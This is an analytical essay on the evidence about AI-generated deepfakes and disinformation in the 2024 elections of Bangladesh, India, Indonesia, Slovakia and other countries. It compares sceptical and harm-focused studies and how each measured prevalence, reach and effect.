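# What elections in Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Slovakia and other countries revealed about AI disinformation in 2024

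## The elections of 2024 and what was feared

In 2024 more people voted in national elections than in any earlier year. *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections* (Asplund, Bicu and colleagues, 2025), written for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, counts 74 national elections and 1.6 billion ballots, with an average turnout of 61 percent. The countries that voted have about half the world's population. Much of this was due to timing, because countries vote every four or five years and the two cycles coincide once in twenty years. Several governments also fell early, which added snap elections.

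The year also came soon after generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video on request, reached the general public. ChatGPT, the best-known example, was released on 30 November 2022. Many officials, researchers and journalists therefore warned that AI-made fakes would disrupt the voting. The warnings came mostly from Europe and the United States, while a large part of the voting took place in South and Southeast Asia.

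### Five countries

Four Asian elections and one European one matter most here.

| Country | Voting days | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 30 September 2023 | Early parliamentary election |
| Bangladesh | 7 January 2024 | General election |
| Pakistan | 8 February 2024 | General election |
| Indonesia | 14 February 2024 | Presidential and legislative elections |
| India | 19 April to 1 June 2024 | General election, in phases |

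"Smaller democracies" is a loose label for countries that usually get less attention. Of the five, only Slovakia is small. India has more than 1.4 billion people, Indonesia has nearly 278 million, and Arab News' *Bangladesh sees low voter turnout in election shunned by opposition* (2024) puts the Bangladeshi electorate at about 119 million.

The word "democracies" should also be used with care. In Bangladesh, the main opposition party, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, boycotted the vote. The ruling Awami League won 223 of 300 seats, and independents, most of them its allies, won another 62. International IDEA's *Bangladesh* (2024) puts official turnout at 40.99 percent, down from 80.00 percent in 2018. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina secured a fourth consecutive term, but within months, in the summer of 2024, mass protests led to her resignation and an interim government took over, according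 to a later International IDEA note.

Sumon Rahman, a fact-checker and media researcher in Dhaka, told the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM (2024) that investment in fakes had stayed low because the contest lost momentum once the opposition boycotted it. If Rahman is right, a quiet campaign in Bangladesh is weak evidence that AI fakes are harmless, since fewer people had a reason to make them.

Slovakia voted three months before 2024 began, but its election shaped the fears for the year that followed. *Slovakia's 2023 early parliamentary elections*, a report by observers from the OSCE, Europe's regional security organisation, describes the vote as competitive and pluralistic but the campaign as highly polarised. In the last days of the campaign, an AI-made recording of an opposition leader spread online and became the standard example of what might happen elsewhere.

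### Terms

*Disinformation* is false information that someone spreads to mislead. A party worker who invents and spreads a story that polling stations have closed early is spreading disinformation. *Misinformation* is any false information, whatever the intent, so it also covers the story when a voter who believes it forwards it to relatives.

A *deepfake* is realistic audio, video or imagery made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. On the eve of the Bangladeshi vote, two deepfake videos on Facebook falsely showed the independent candidates Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum announcing their withdrawal from the race.

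Deepfakes are older than ChatGPT, and not all of them are disinformation. In February 2020, before a state election in Delhi, videos showed the politician Manoj Tiwari addressing voters in Hindi, English and a dialect from Haryana. According to BOOM, Tiwari had filmed only the Hindi version, and an algorithm that matches lip movements to new speech produced the others. The altered videos gave voters a false impression of Tiwari's language skills but arguably not of his message.

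A *cheapfake* is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing, relabelling or reusing real material, such as footage of an old riot with a new date on it. False *photocards*, graphics in the style of a news outlet's social media posts, are usually cheapfakes too, and are a common form of forgery in Bangladesh.

A *voice clone* is AI-made speech that imitates a particular person. The obvious case is a two-minute recording from Slovakia in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss buying votes. Bloomberg Law's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* described it on 29 September 2023, a day before the vote.

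A *silence period* is a legally fixed time before a vote when campaigning must stop and, in some countries, election coverage must too. If the period covers the 48 hours before a Saturday vote, a fake recording that appears on Thursday evening circulates while the law keeps candidates, and perhaps broadcasters, from responding as they normally would. Many of the feared scenarios are therefore set in the last two days of a campaign.

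### Prevalence, reach and effect

People who disagree about AI and elections are often measuring different things. *Prevalence* is the share of a defined body of content that is AI-made. *Reach* is the number of people who saw an item. *Effect* is the change in belief, turnout or vote that the item caused. One of these can be high while another is low.

In a hypothetical country with ten million voters, a million political posts circulate during the campaign, and spammers use a chatbot to write 300,000 of them. The prevalence of AI-made content is 30 percent, which would make an alarming headline. But the posts are dull, only 100,000 people ever see one, and nobody's vote changes.

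Suppose instead that there is a single AI-made item, a voice clone of a party leader insulting pensioners, with a prevalence of one in a million. Television covers it, so four million people hear it, a reach of 40 percent of the electorate. Most of them already dislike the leader or do not believe the clip. Two thousand change their vote, an effect of 0.02 percent.

Or suppose the single item is a video of a local candidate announcing a withdrawal that never happened. Only 5,000 people see it, but they all live in the same constituency, and 1,500 of the candidate's supporters stay home because of it. The candidate loses by 1,200 votes. The video decided the seat, but it would barely register in measures of prevalence and reach.

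Much of the published evidence does not measure how common AI fakes were, how many voters saw them, or whether they changed any votes. An *incident list*, a collection of reported cases of AI use in elections, cannot show prevalence because it does not count everything else that circulated. A longer list does not show that more people saw fakes, either. Asplund and colleagues found misinformation or disinformation that damaged the credibility of politicians or of the voting process in 43 of the year's national elections. That count is useful, but it covers falsehoods of every origin and does not show how many voters saw them or whether any votes changed.

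### The chain behind the fear

The fear was that generative AI would make fakes cheap to produce, so there would be more and better ones, more voters would see them, and votes would change or voters would lose trust in the result. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

The claim that AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce has the best support. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that propagandists once had to choose between a few careful forgeries and many crude ones. General-purpose AI removes that trade-off because its output is very cheap and people often cannot tell it from human work. Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler, writing for the Munich Security Conference (2024), say that forgers now need much less editing software, technical skill and knowledge of the audience's language. They add that networks of automated accounts have become cheaper to run and harder to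 spot, and that harmless AI-written articles can fill out a sham news site to make its one false story look respectable.

*Harmful Hallucinations* (McKay, Tenove and colleagues, 2024) makes the more modest claim that AI lowers the cost of tactics that already plague social media. Lower costs lead to many more fakes only if cost was what held forgers back. Someone who can already put a false caption on an old video for free saves little by generating a new one with AI.

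It was less clear whether more fakes would mean more exposure. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* expected overlapping campaigns to overwhelm social media companies' moderators, and false messages to become more personal and move into less visible channels such as WhatsApp. Other researchers, whose view the *International AI Safety Report* also records, think that manipulators mostly lack ways to reach people, not material. On this view, a thousand new fakes without an audience add very little, because voters have no more time to look at them than before.

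The harm then depends on how exposure affects voters. Ferrara (2024), in *Charting the landscape of nefarious uses of generative artificial intelligence*, describes the standard worry that one deepfake of a candidate behaving badly could spread widely and colour voters' views before anyone debunks it. Ferrara adds that people tend to trust realistic sound and pictures more than text. The Forum warned of much wider effects, from doubts about the legitimacy of new governments to violent protest and terrorism, and in extreme cases the collapse of states. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, doubt that exposure does much to change votes, because voters come to a campaign with loyalties, often formed early in life, and new information usually shifts their views only slightly and briefly.

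The steps between making a fake and changing a vote multiply, so if AI raises the number of fakes a hundredfold but no more people see them, there are no additional viewers to influence. There is plenty of proof that AI makes fakes cheap to produce, but by itself it is little evidence of an effect on votes. Prevalence measures the supply of fakes, reach measures exposure, and effect measures the change in votes. A finding about one should not be treated as a finding about the others.

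Two other fears could come true even in a country where hardly any voter ever saw a deepfake. One was that politicians would exploit the mere existence of fakes. The Forum noted that questioning whether something is fabricated may be enough, even without a forgery. Researchers use the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The other fear was that governments would use the fight against false information as a pretext to silence opponents and journalists.

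### How widespread the fear was

The most quoted evidence of alarm is the ranking in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024). Between 4 September and 9 October 2023, the Forum asked 1,490 experts from universities, business, government and civil society to rate the severity of 34 global risks. Misinformation and disinformation ranked as the most severe risk over the next two years, with an average score of 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Slovakia held its election during the survey period.

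That first-place ranking covers persistent false information of any kind, not only the AI-generated kind, though the World Economic Forum's (2024) summary attributed the growing concern in large part to AI's potential to flood the world with false narratives. The Forum also asked respondents to choose up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and 53 percent chose AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, second only to extreme weather at 66 percent. Yet the same experts ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th over two years. Simon and Altay cite that item as one of the severe two-year risks on the Forum's list, which the 2024 ranking hardly supports. The experts were worried about false information, and about AI as a better way to produce it.

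The Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies about threats to their own countries. False information ranked first in India but 18th in Indonesia, compared with 6th in the United States and 8th in the European Union. The experts' general alarm therefore did not reliably indicate what business leaders expected in individual countries. The Forum's map of these rankings has no figure for Bangladesh or Pakistan, leaves Slovakia out of the European Union's score, and dates Indonesia's February election to March.

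AI researchers were at least as worried. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, and asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. Eighty-six percent said the spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 79 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. No other scenario scored higher, including AI helping dangerous groups build weapons such as engineered viruses.

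The question covered the next thirty years, so these percentages are not a prediction about 2024. Grace and colleagues note that a respondent might call a scenario concerning because it seemed likely or because it seemed disastrous, and the answers don't show which. Only 15 percent of the researchers they contacted took part, and skill in building AI does not particularly qualify someone to predict how voters behave.

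Ordinary people shared the worry. For the Reuters Institute's *What do people want?*, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed about 2,000 people in each of eight countries: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, 84 percent were somewhat or very concerned about the use of generative AI to create fake content. Ipsos did the survey in October 2024, after all five elections in the table above, and did not include any of those five countries. The figure shows that the concern persisted, but it is not a forecast either.

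In an American survey reported in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), almost 40 percent of respondents were "extremely concerned" that realistic AI-made photos and audio could be used to manipulate an election, and another 18 percent were "very concerned". This was the greatest of the eight worries the survey asked about, ahead of scam calls and robot carers. People outside rich countries were also concerned. The Munich Security Conference cites a 2023 poll for UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, in which majorities in all 16 countries surveyed worried about AI and disinformation.

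Experts and the public shared the fear, but it was vague. Most of these surveys measured worry, which can't be proved wrong because it has no date or threshold. The Forum's question about a global crisis in 2024 comes closest to a testable forecast, but respondents could answer it without saying which country would be affected, how large the crisis would be or how it would happen. This vagueness is one reason why people who have since looked at much the same events disagree about what happened.

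Simon and Altay argue that the predicted disruption did not happen, and that older influences on voters, including politicians' own willingness to lie, far outweighed AI. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* argues that AI changed less than people expected but still did harm in other ways, such as last-minute attempts to keep people from voting and politicians dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Carr and Köhler think it is too early to say, because the tools are becoming more persuasive, AI-made content is becoming more common, and one quiet year is weak evidence about the next.

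## The view that the predicted disruption did not happen

The security researcher Bruce Schneier said in December 2024 that AI fakes did not seem to have decided any election he knew of (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*, 2024). Calvet-Bademunt's *The AI Election Panic* (2025) describes a consensus that the fears were significantly overblown. Two pairs of authors have tried to explain why. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined known AI fakes one by one in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published in December 2024 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Simon and Altay, writing for the same institute in 2025, started from decades of research on how campaigns affect voters.

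Both pairs had offered their explanations before the 2024 elections. In early 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to researchers, and many experts expected an explosion of misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan replied, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag*, that the cost of producing lies was not what held influence campaigns back. "We could be wrong about this," they added, and proposed that people rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use over the next few months.

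### Seventy-eight known cases

WIRED, an American technology magazine, kept a list of known cases of people using AI to make political content during elections worldwide in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases and judged whether the maker of each meant to deceive. They counted a fabricated recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's honest question, or a speech that a candidate openly translated with AI.

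Half the cases, 39, involved no intent to deceive. In 19 of the 22 cases that involved campaigning, the apparent aim was to improve the campaign's material rather than to mislead anyone. One candidate in California, who had lost his voice to laryngitis, typed messages at meet-and-greets and openly used a clone of his voice to read them out. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars as presenters to protect themselves from government retaliation.

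Four of the 78 cases were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. Kapoor and Narayanan set these aside as a different problem, which leaves 74 political cases. Of those, 35 were deceptive, which is very few for a whole year of elections.

They then estimated what it would have cost to make something similar to each of the 39 deceptive items without AI, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. WIRED had mistakenly listed one video that was made with a hired stage actor and no AI.

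The most notorious American case was a phone call before the New Hampshire primary in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. Up to 20,000 voters received it, by Calvet-Bademunt's account. The call was a fixed recording, so a competent impersonator could have made it without AI. American rules against such calls predate voice cloning, and the regulator fined the man responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that many people believed the president was phoning them personally to ask them to stay at home.

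The analysis by Kapoor and Narayanan is careful, but its sample is weak because an incident list includes only what somebody noticed. A commenter on the newsletter version of their essay, who claimed to contribute to WIRED, wrote that people make AI content every day that nobody recognises as AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a list of 78 could mean either that there were few fakes or that many entries are missing. They are somewhat reassured by a list from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, which has 133 entries over a longer period, but two lists of reported cases can easily miss the same things.

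The even split between deceptive and non-deceptive cases is especially fragile. Forgers hide their use of AI, while campaigns that label their AI videos want people to know, so a list of noticed cases probably undercounts forgeries. Reporters looking for scandal bias the list in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger. The categories are also rough. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, sorted the combined cases from two trackers into seven practices, including informing, dissenting, defaming and impersonating, but could only call some uses obscure.

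The cost estimate is more reliable because it concerns each item separately. But the fakes most likely to escape notice are the very good ones, which would have been the most expensive to make by hand.

### Would forgers have bothered without AI?

Kapoor and Narayanan show that somebody could have made each fake cheaply without AI. They do not show that somebody would have.

Small obstacles can deter people from using AI tools. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers and journalists in both places and, in India, people who make political content, such as consultants and influencers. Indian fact-checkers said that use of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs fell when the company introduced a fee of one dollar a month. Daepp and colleagues think the dollar mattered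 less than the payment account, which tied each user to a name. This evidence is only an observation by fact-checkers, but if it is right, the few hundred dollars it costs to hire a human impersonator understates the obstacle to that older method, because the impersonator could also identify the forger.

AI fakes also take less time and skill to make than they once did. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company in India, told Tech Policy Press in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning Is Underway in India* that a face-swap video once took him seven days, but now takes less than three minutes, costs under $5 and requires no coding. His older method also used AI, so this is not a comparison with editing by hand, but it does show how quickly making fakes became easier. At Jadoun's price, a volunteer could try out a hundred fakes for under $500. At $300 each, they would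 cost $30,000, and the volunteer would give up. The difference hardly matters to a national party with money to spend.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best reply would be that, without AI, the volunteer would have told the same lie more crudely. People made plenty of cheapfakes in 2024. Someone cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict victory for Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* describes another video, which hundreds of users shared. Its maker had doctored old footage with basic editing tools so that Home Minister Amit Shah appeared to say the ruling party wanted to scrap quotas for disadvantaged castes. In the United States, the News Literacy Project, an education charity, found seven times as many cheapfakes as AI-made items among the election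 falsehoods it recorded. Fact-checkers in India and Bangladesh also found far more cheapfakes than deepfakes.

I think this reply is good if the concern is the total amount of lying. AI may have produced some fakes that would not otherwise exist without adding much to the number of false stories. The 78 cases cannot settle this, because AI tools were available during every 2024 election and there is no comparable election without them.

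### Distribution and demand

The larger claim behind the study is that the supply of falsehoods was never the main limit on their spread. In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in June 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that getting a lie into people's feeds is much harder than making it, and that generative AI does not make it any easier. Their example was a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market. The image was poor, with fence bars that blurred into each other. It spread because the hoaxer had a verified Twitter account that looked like a news organisation's, and other verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. The hoaxer could have used an old photograph of a bombing to the same effect.

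By December 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan had put more weight on demand for misinformation. They argue that people look for information that fits what they already believe and check it less strictly when they find it. A false story therefore does best among those who already agree with its message, even if it is crudely made, and opponents reject it however convincing it looks. If a partisan already reads ten invented stories a day about the other side, an eleventh competes for the same attention and wins over nobody new. So Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect disruption to be "just a matter of time" as the tools improve. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accept that 2024 was calm but warn against mistaking that for stability.

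The claim about distribution is the more doubtful of the two. The same 2023 essay also notes that on algorithmic feeds like TikTok's, only a video's content matters, not who made it, and that synthetic videos had already drawn tens of millions of views. A forger there does not need a verified account. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs*, a newsletter post responding to Kapoor and Narayanan, likewise treats the effect of AI on distribution as an open question. Campaigns can also pay for distribution. Daepp and colleagues describe a grey market in which parties hire influencers, pay for posts on pages with large audiences and message voters directly on encrypted apps.

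All of that costs money with or without AI, so it does not refute the argument. A finding about spam comes closer to refuting it. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that people who want to push a hashtag up the trending list now ask ChatGPT for many different captions, because fact-checkers notice when hundreds of accounts post identical text. Humans still do the posting, but the varied captions keep the operation from being caught, which makes distribution cheaper. Experiments cited in the paper also found that people are more likely to mistake varied posts for a real consensus than identical ones.

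Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, told the same interviewers that a large volume of content can also be used to crowd out other discussion before the vote. The aim is to distract people, so they don't have to believe the content. Simon and Altay doubt that flooding works, since most people get their political news from a few sources they trust and would have little reason to look at the added content. Their objection is reasonable where such sources exist and are free to report.

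The demand argument is also limited, since its authors say it fits best in polarised, close races between parties with similar means of reaching voters, where supporters on both sides already get all the misinformation they want. Slovakia in 2023 roughly fits that description. Bangladesh does not, because the main opposition party boycotted the vote. Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless use Bangladesh as evidence that cheapfakes outnumbered deepfakes. The count may be right, but it cannot show that voters in such a one-sided contest already had all the misinformation they wanted.

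### Why messages move few votes

Simon and Altay make a broader argument, which one can set out as four premises.

1. Attempts to persuade large numbers of people have small effects.
2. Attention is scarce, so most content never reaches the voters it is meant for.
3. Tailoring messages to individuals adds little.
4. Party loyalty, identity and material circumstances shape votes much more than messages do.

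If these claims hold, AI can make campaign messages cheaper, slicker and more personal without changing many votes, because messages matter little in campaigns.

The evidence for small effects is the best part of the paper. It comes mostly from field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which real voters receive a campaign's messages and compare them with the rest. Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 such experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found that the average effect on candidate choice was zero. They then ran nine more, which also averaged zero. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested an eight-month social media advertising campaign among two million voters considered open to persuasion. About 1.7 million of them received an average of 754 ads each. The campaign caused small differences in turnout, detectable only because the experiment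 was so large. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate.

These are good experiments, and anyone who expects a deepfake to swing millions of votes has to explain why it would do much more than 754 ads did. But removing all political ads from a feed removes both sides' ads. If their effects mostly cancel out, the null result is little evidence about a country where only one side can afford to advertise. A small effect can also reverse a close result.

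A fake recording also differs from an advertisement because voters know that advertisers want something from them, whereas a forgery is presented as fact. Simon and Altay themselves note that people quickly change their minds about facts when trusted sources agree, as when nearly everyone accepted within days that Queen Elizabeth II had died. They answer that AI can improve a picture but not the reputation of whoever posts it. Viewers will believe a shaky phone video from the BBC before a polished one from a stranger. Forgers have long got around this by stealing a trusted name, as the makers of Bangladesh's false photocards do. But photocards can be made without AI, so the example supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument as much as it weakens Simon and Altay's.

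The more serious problem is that nearly all the experiments took place in the United States, where voters have unusually well-studied and durable party loyalties. Simon and Altay concede that they draw heavily on evidence from democracies and less on evidence from countries outside the rich West. They add that it would be paternalistic to assume that people in the Global South are easier to fool, and they cite a pooled analysis of studies in 40 countries, with more than 194,000 participants, in which people were good at telling false news from true and erred on the side of disbelief. This addresses the charge of gullibility but not the worry about loyalty, because a sensible voter with no settled party may still move further than an American partisan on hearing the same claim. These experiments cannot show how far voters in Indonesia or Pakistan would move.

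Simon and Altay rely on research showing that false and inflammatory content mainly reaches a narrow fringe of people who seek it out. They make an exception for a "data void", a subject on which little other information is available. AI-made content could have more effect there, though they see no reason why it should be more effective than an ordinary falsehood. Laws that impose a silence period before a vote come close to creating a data void in the last hours.

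There are several reasons to doubt that personalised messages are more effective. In experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), messages written by the AI model GPT-4 persuaded people, but versions tailored to the reader were not statistically significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Tailoring also needs detailed and current data about each voter, which many parties lack and many countries restrict. AI does not make messages cheaper to deliver, and voters tend to dislike messages that seem to draw on too much personal information. Campaigns also do not use AI in every way they could. A post-election report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the American Democrats, found that most campaign teams used AI for emails, social media posts and event logistics.

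Practice in India went a little further. Daepp and colleagues saw videos adapted to the caste and occupation of the audience, although nobody measured whether they worked. The evidence is also mostly about single messages. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models, and later experiments with chatbots have made that possibility harder to dismiss. In 2025, Simon and Altay could answer that hardly anyone talked to a chatbot about the news, since 7 percent of respondents in a survey of 46 markets that year did so. That answer is becoming outdated, because *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that millions of people now use chatbots to find out about elections.

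Simon and Altay's most striking evidence that identity and circumstances weigh heavily on how people vote is about couples. Long-term partners talk closely and constantly, but researchers find that people mostly choose partners who already agree with them, and that the partners' views converge modestly at most afterward. It seems odd to expect a stranger's video to have more influence. Still, even if identity and circumstances explain most votes, the remaining undecided voters can be enough to settle a close race, so this premise supports a claim about the average voter much better than a claim about every result.

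### A rival explanation for the same quiet year

Daepp and colleagues agree that deceptive deepfakes of politicians were rare in 2024, but they dispute the reasons. They argue that people were deterred by fear of prosecution and of losing their reputation, and that limits on technology and distribution did little to stop anyone with money or skill. An influencer who had once been arrested told them he had become more careful about facts. The owner of a popular Instagram page said that the industry was small and that clients would drop him if they caught him doing something shady. Many Indian creators therefore made their AI images obviously cartoonish, and found that the message still got through.

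The two explanations lead to different predictions. If demand is already met, AI fakes should remain marginal whoever makes them. If law and reputation held makers back, then those with neither to lose, such as foreign governments or anonymous networks of accounts, should increasingly use AI. Daepp and colleagues point out that scam advertisements and sexual deepfakes did multiply, and that their makers have little reputation to protect. But scams need only one victim at a time, so a shortage of distribution would not hold them back either, and the comparison does not show which explanation is right. The interviews are also limited, because the team spoke to content creators only in India, and people who make a living from political content have an incentive to describe themselves as cautious.

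Simon and Altay limit their optimistic reading to broadly democratic systems, where voters choose their rulers in competitive elections. They say AI is hardly needed where the outcome is fixed in advance, and that censorship, intimidation and internet shutdowns are bigger threats there. They admit that AI might strengthen those tools and that evidence from such countries is thin. Bangladesh's 2024 election is either a borderline case or outside the scope of their claim.

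Their last argument is that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, the effect would have shown up somewhere, for example as a gap between polls and results, even with poor data. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones. The argument is persuasive for a shift of ten points but much less so for a shift of one, because polls are off by that much in ordinary years. Where pollsters publish little, or nothing in the final days, a larger shift could pass unnoticed.

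## The view that the harm was real but took other forms

Polls and vote counts can show only the harm that changes votes, and a fake can hurt someone without changing any. If a fake pornographic video of a candidate spreads, she may win her seat by the expected margin and then decide never to stand again. Many researchers therefore think that "did it swing the vote?" is too narrow a question. *Brave New Ballot*, published by IFES, a non-profit that supports election authorities, argues that misuse of AI can affect democracy without changing who wins. The sceptics wrote mostly about deception, but Tenove, McKay and Tworek, in *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections*, also list pollution of the information system and harassment as harmful uses.

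People who take this view usually concede that AI falsehoods have not been shown to change how people voted. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that researchers at the institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, had found no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods meaningfully affected election results in 2024. The reasons are close to Kapoor and Narayanan's. Few AI falsehoods circulated compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message. But Stockwell also reported that some voters could not tell whether election material was genuine, and that the faces of women politicians had appeared in deepfake pornography. People disagree about how much such harms matter and how good the evidence for them is.

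### The 215 incidents

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, lists almost three times as many cases as WIRED in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). Its researchers searched government statements, research and news reports from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, and recorded 215 incidents, with at least one in 80 percent of the countries. Nine in ten incidents involved making content, such as audio messages, images, videos and social media posts.

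IPIE's researchers could not trace 46 percent of the incidents to a source. Candidates and parties were behind 25 percent, foreign actors behind 20 percent, and others behind the remaining 9 percent. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, reports more of IPIE's results in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. All the foreign incidents were linked to malign uses, and 79 percent of the untraced ones involved suspected political manipulation. Of the incidents involving parties and candidates, 38 percent were beneficial.

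IPIE classed 69 percent of the incidents, about 148, as harmful, but its wording leaves unclear who made that judgement. In its summary, IPIE wrote that these incidents "were described as" harmful. In its press release it wrote that they "were cataloged as" harmful, and Inga Trauthig, who led the analysis, said in the same release that they "were portrayed as" harmful. "Described" and "portrayed" suggest that the researchers took the label from the news story or official statement in which they found the incident. If so, 69 percent is the share of incidents that somebody reported as harmful. Measuring the share that actually did harm would require separate evidence about victims or voters.

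Trauthig acknowledged that AI's effect on any particular election is still difficult to measure, but said that harmful misuse had largely eclipsed the technology's potential benefits in 2024. A count of reports cannot support that comparison, because a translated speech that reaches a million villagers and a fake that reaches fifty people would each count once.

Most of the 69 percent probably comes from foreign and untraced incidents. Counting every foreign incident as harmful gives 20 points, and counting "suspected political manipulation" as harmful adds 36 from the untraced incidents (79 percent of 46). Together they make up 56 of the 69 points, before counting anything parties and candidates did. The categories may not line up this neatly, but if this rough sum is about right, nobody knows who made the content in slightly more than half of the harmful incidents, and the judgement that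 someone was manipulating voters in those cases rests on suspicion.

Later writers have both overstated and understated the harm in IPIE's figures. CIVICUS calls the 215 incidents cases of "AI-generated deepfake electoral disinformation", but the label fits only some of them. IPIE set out to record every reported political use of generative AI, including attempts to target voters more precisely, and CIVICUS itself notes that some of these uses were beneficial. Oman Observer's *AI is starting to wear down democracy* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, makes the opposite mistake. It cites the 25 percent of incidents that came from candidates as proof that not all uses were nefarious, with translated speeches as an example. By IPIE's figures, only about 20 of those 54 or so incidents were beneficial.

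The number of incidents recorded in each country also reflects press coverage. India and the United States had the most, with 30 each, although India has about four times as many people. Belgium, Finland, Mozambique and Panama were among the countries with the fewest, some with only one. CIVICUS suggests that thin press coverage, limited internet access and restrictions on free expression may explain the low counts. A low count in a poor country with few reporters is therefore weak evidence that its voters saw few fakes.

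The list does show that people used generative AI for politics in about 40 countries within two years of ChatGPT's release, and that parties were among the main identified users. The sceptics would not deny either point.

### Manipulation with and without AI

A list of AI incidents leaves out propaganda made by other means. *Safeguarding Democracy* (Heinmaa and Schaible, 2025), an EU-funded study for International IDEA, found coordinated campaigns to manipulate online information in all seven countries it covered: Bangladesh, Ghana, Indonesia, Mexico, Mongolia, Pakistan and South Africa. The false stories often came from local elites trying to hold on to power, and many aimed to discredit the election authorities or the result. Yet the study concludes that generative AI "has not yet had a serious impact on election campaigning". It adds that opponents of repressive governments have used the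 same tools to get their message out.

The harm in these seven countries was therefore real, but very little of it depended on AI. This fits Simon and Altay's opinion that attention to AI distracts from more structural threats to democracy, such as laws and practices that keep people from voting. Heinmaa and Schaible see AI as an accelerant. They argue that developing countries are more exposed because regulators, officials and civic groups there have less capacity to notice manipulation and stop it. Their argument is sensible, but they mostly describe AI's own contribution as what it "could" or "has the potential to" do, so these claims are forecasts about later elections.

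The best evidence that AI already had effects in 2024 that a search for deepfakes would miss comes from interviews by Daepp and colleagues in Taiwan and India. Fact-checkers and officials in both places had expected hostile deceptions, but they saw few of them and a great deal of other AI-made material. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, told the team that people in India had used AI for only two political purposes, voter outreach and memes.

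Daepp and colleagues sort AI depictions of politicians by whether the AI use is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | "Soft fake": Prime Minister Modi's likeness on a dancing rapper | "Auth fake": a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's approval |
| **Hostile** | "Deep roast": two Indian opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake": a member of the US Congress seems to back a Taiwanese party |

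They use the word "deepfake" only for hidden attacks, a narrower sense than usual. The table helps explain why searches for deception find so little, since those searches cover one of its four cells. It also shows that deception and hostility are separate. Anyone can see that a deep roast is fake, but it may still teach viewers to despise its target. Indian interviewees feared that AI content would deepen religious and caste divisions and set off violence, which cartoons can do as well as forgeries can.

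Other uses of AI do not depict a politician. Taiwan's government once sent out an alert about a satellite passing overhead, and the English translation called it a missile. People then used AI to vary the wording of a flurry of posts meant to shape how the public understood the event. Ethan Tu, founder of the research group Taiwan AI Labs, noticed accounts that quarrelled on a Taiwanese forum while also joining American arguments in good English. He thought no real person could switch languages so fast and so well.

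Taiwanese fact-checkers also used to recognise foreign operations by mistakes in converting the mainland's simplified Chinese characters into Taiwan's traditional ones, but AI is removing that clue. Content farms, websites that mass-produce articles for advertising money, have moved into video, which fact-checkers find harder to trace because most video platforms have no reverse search.

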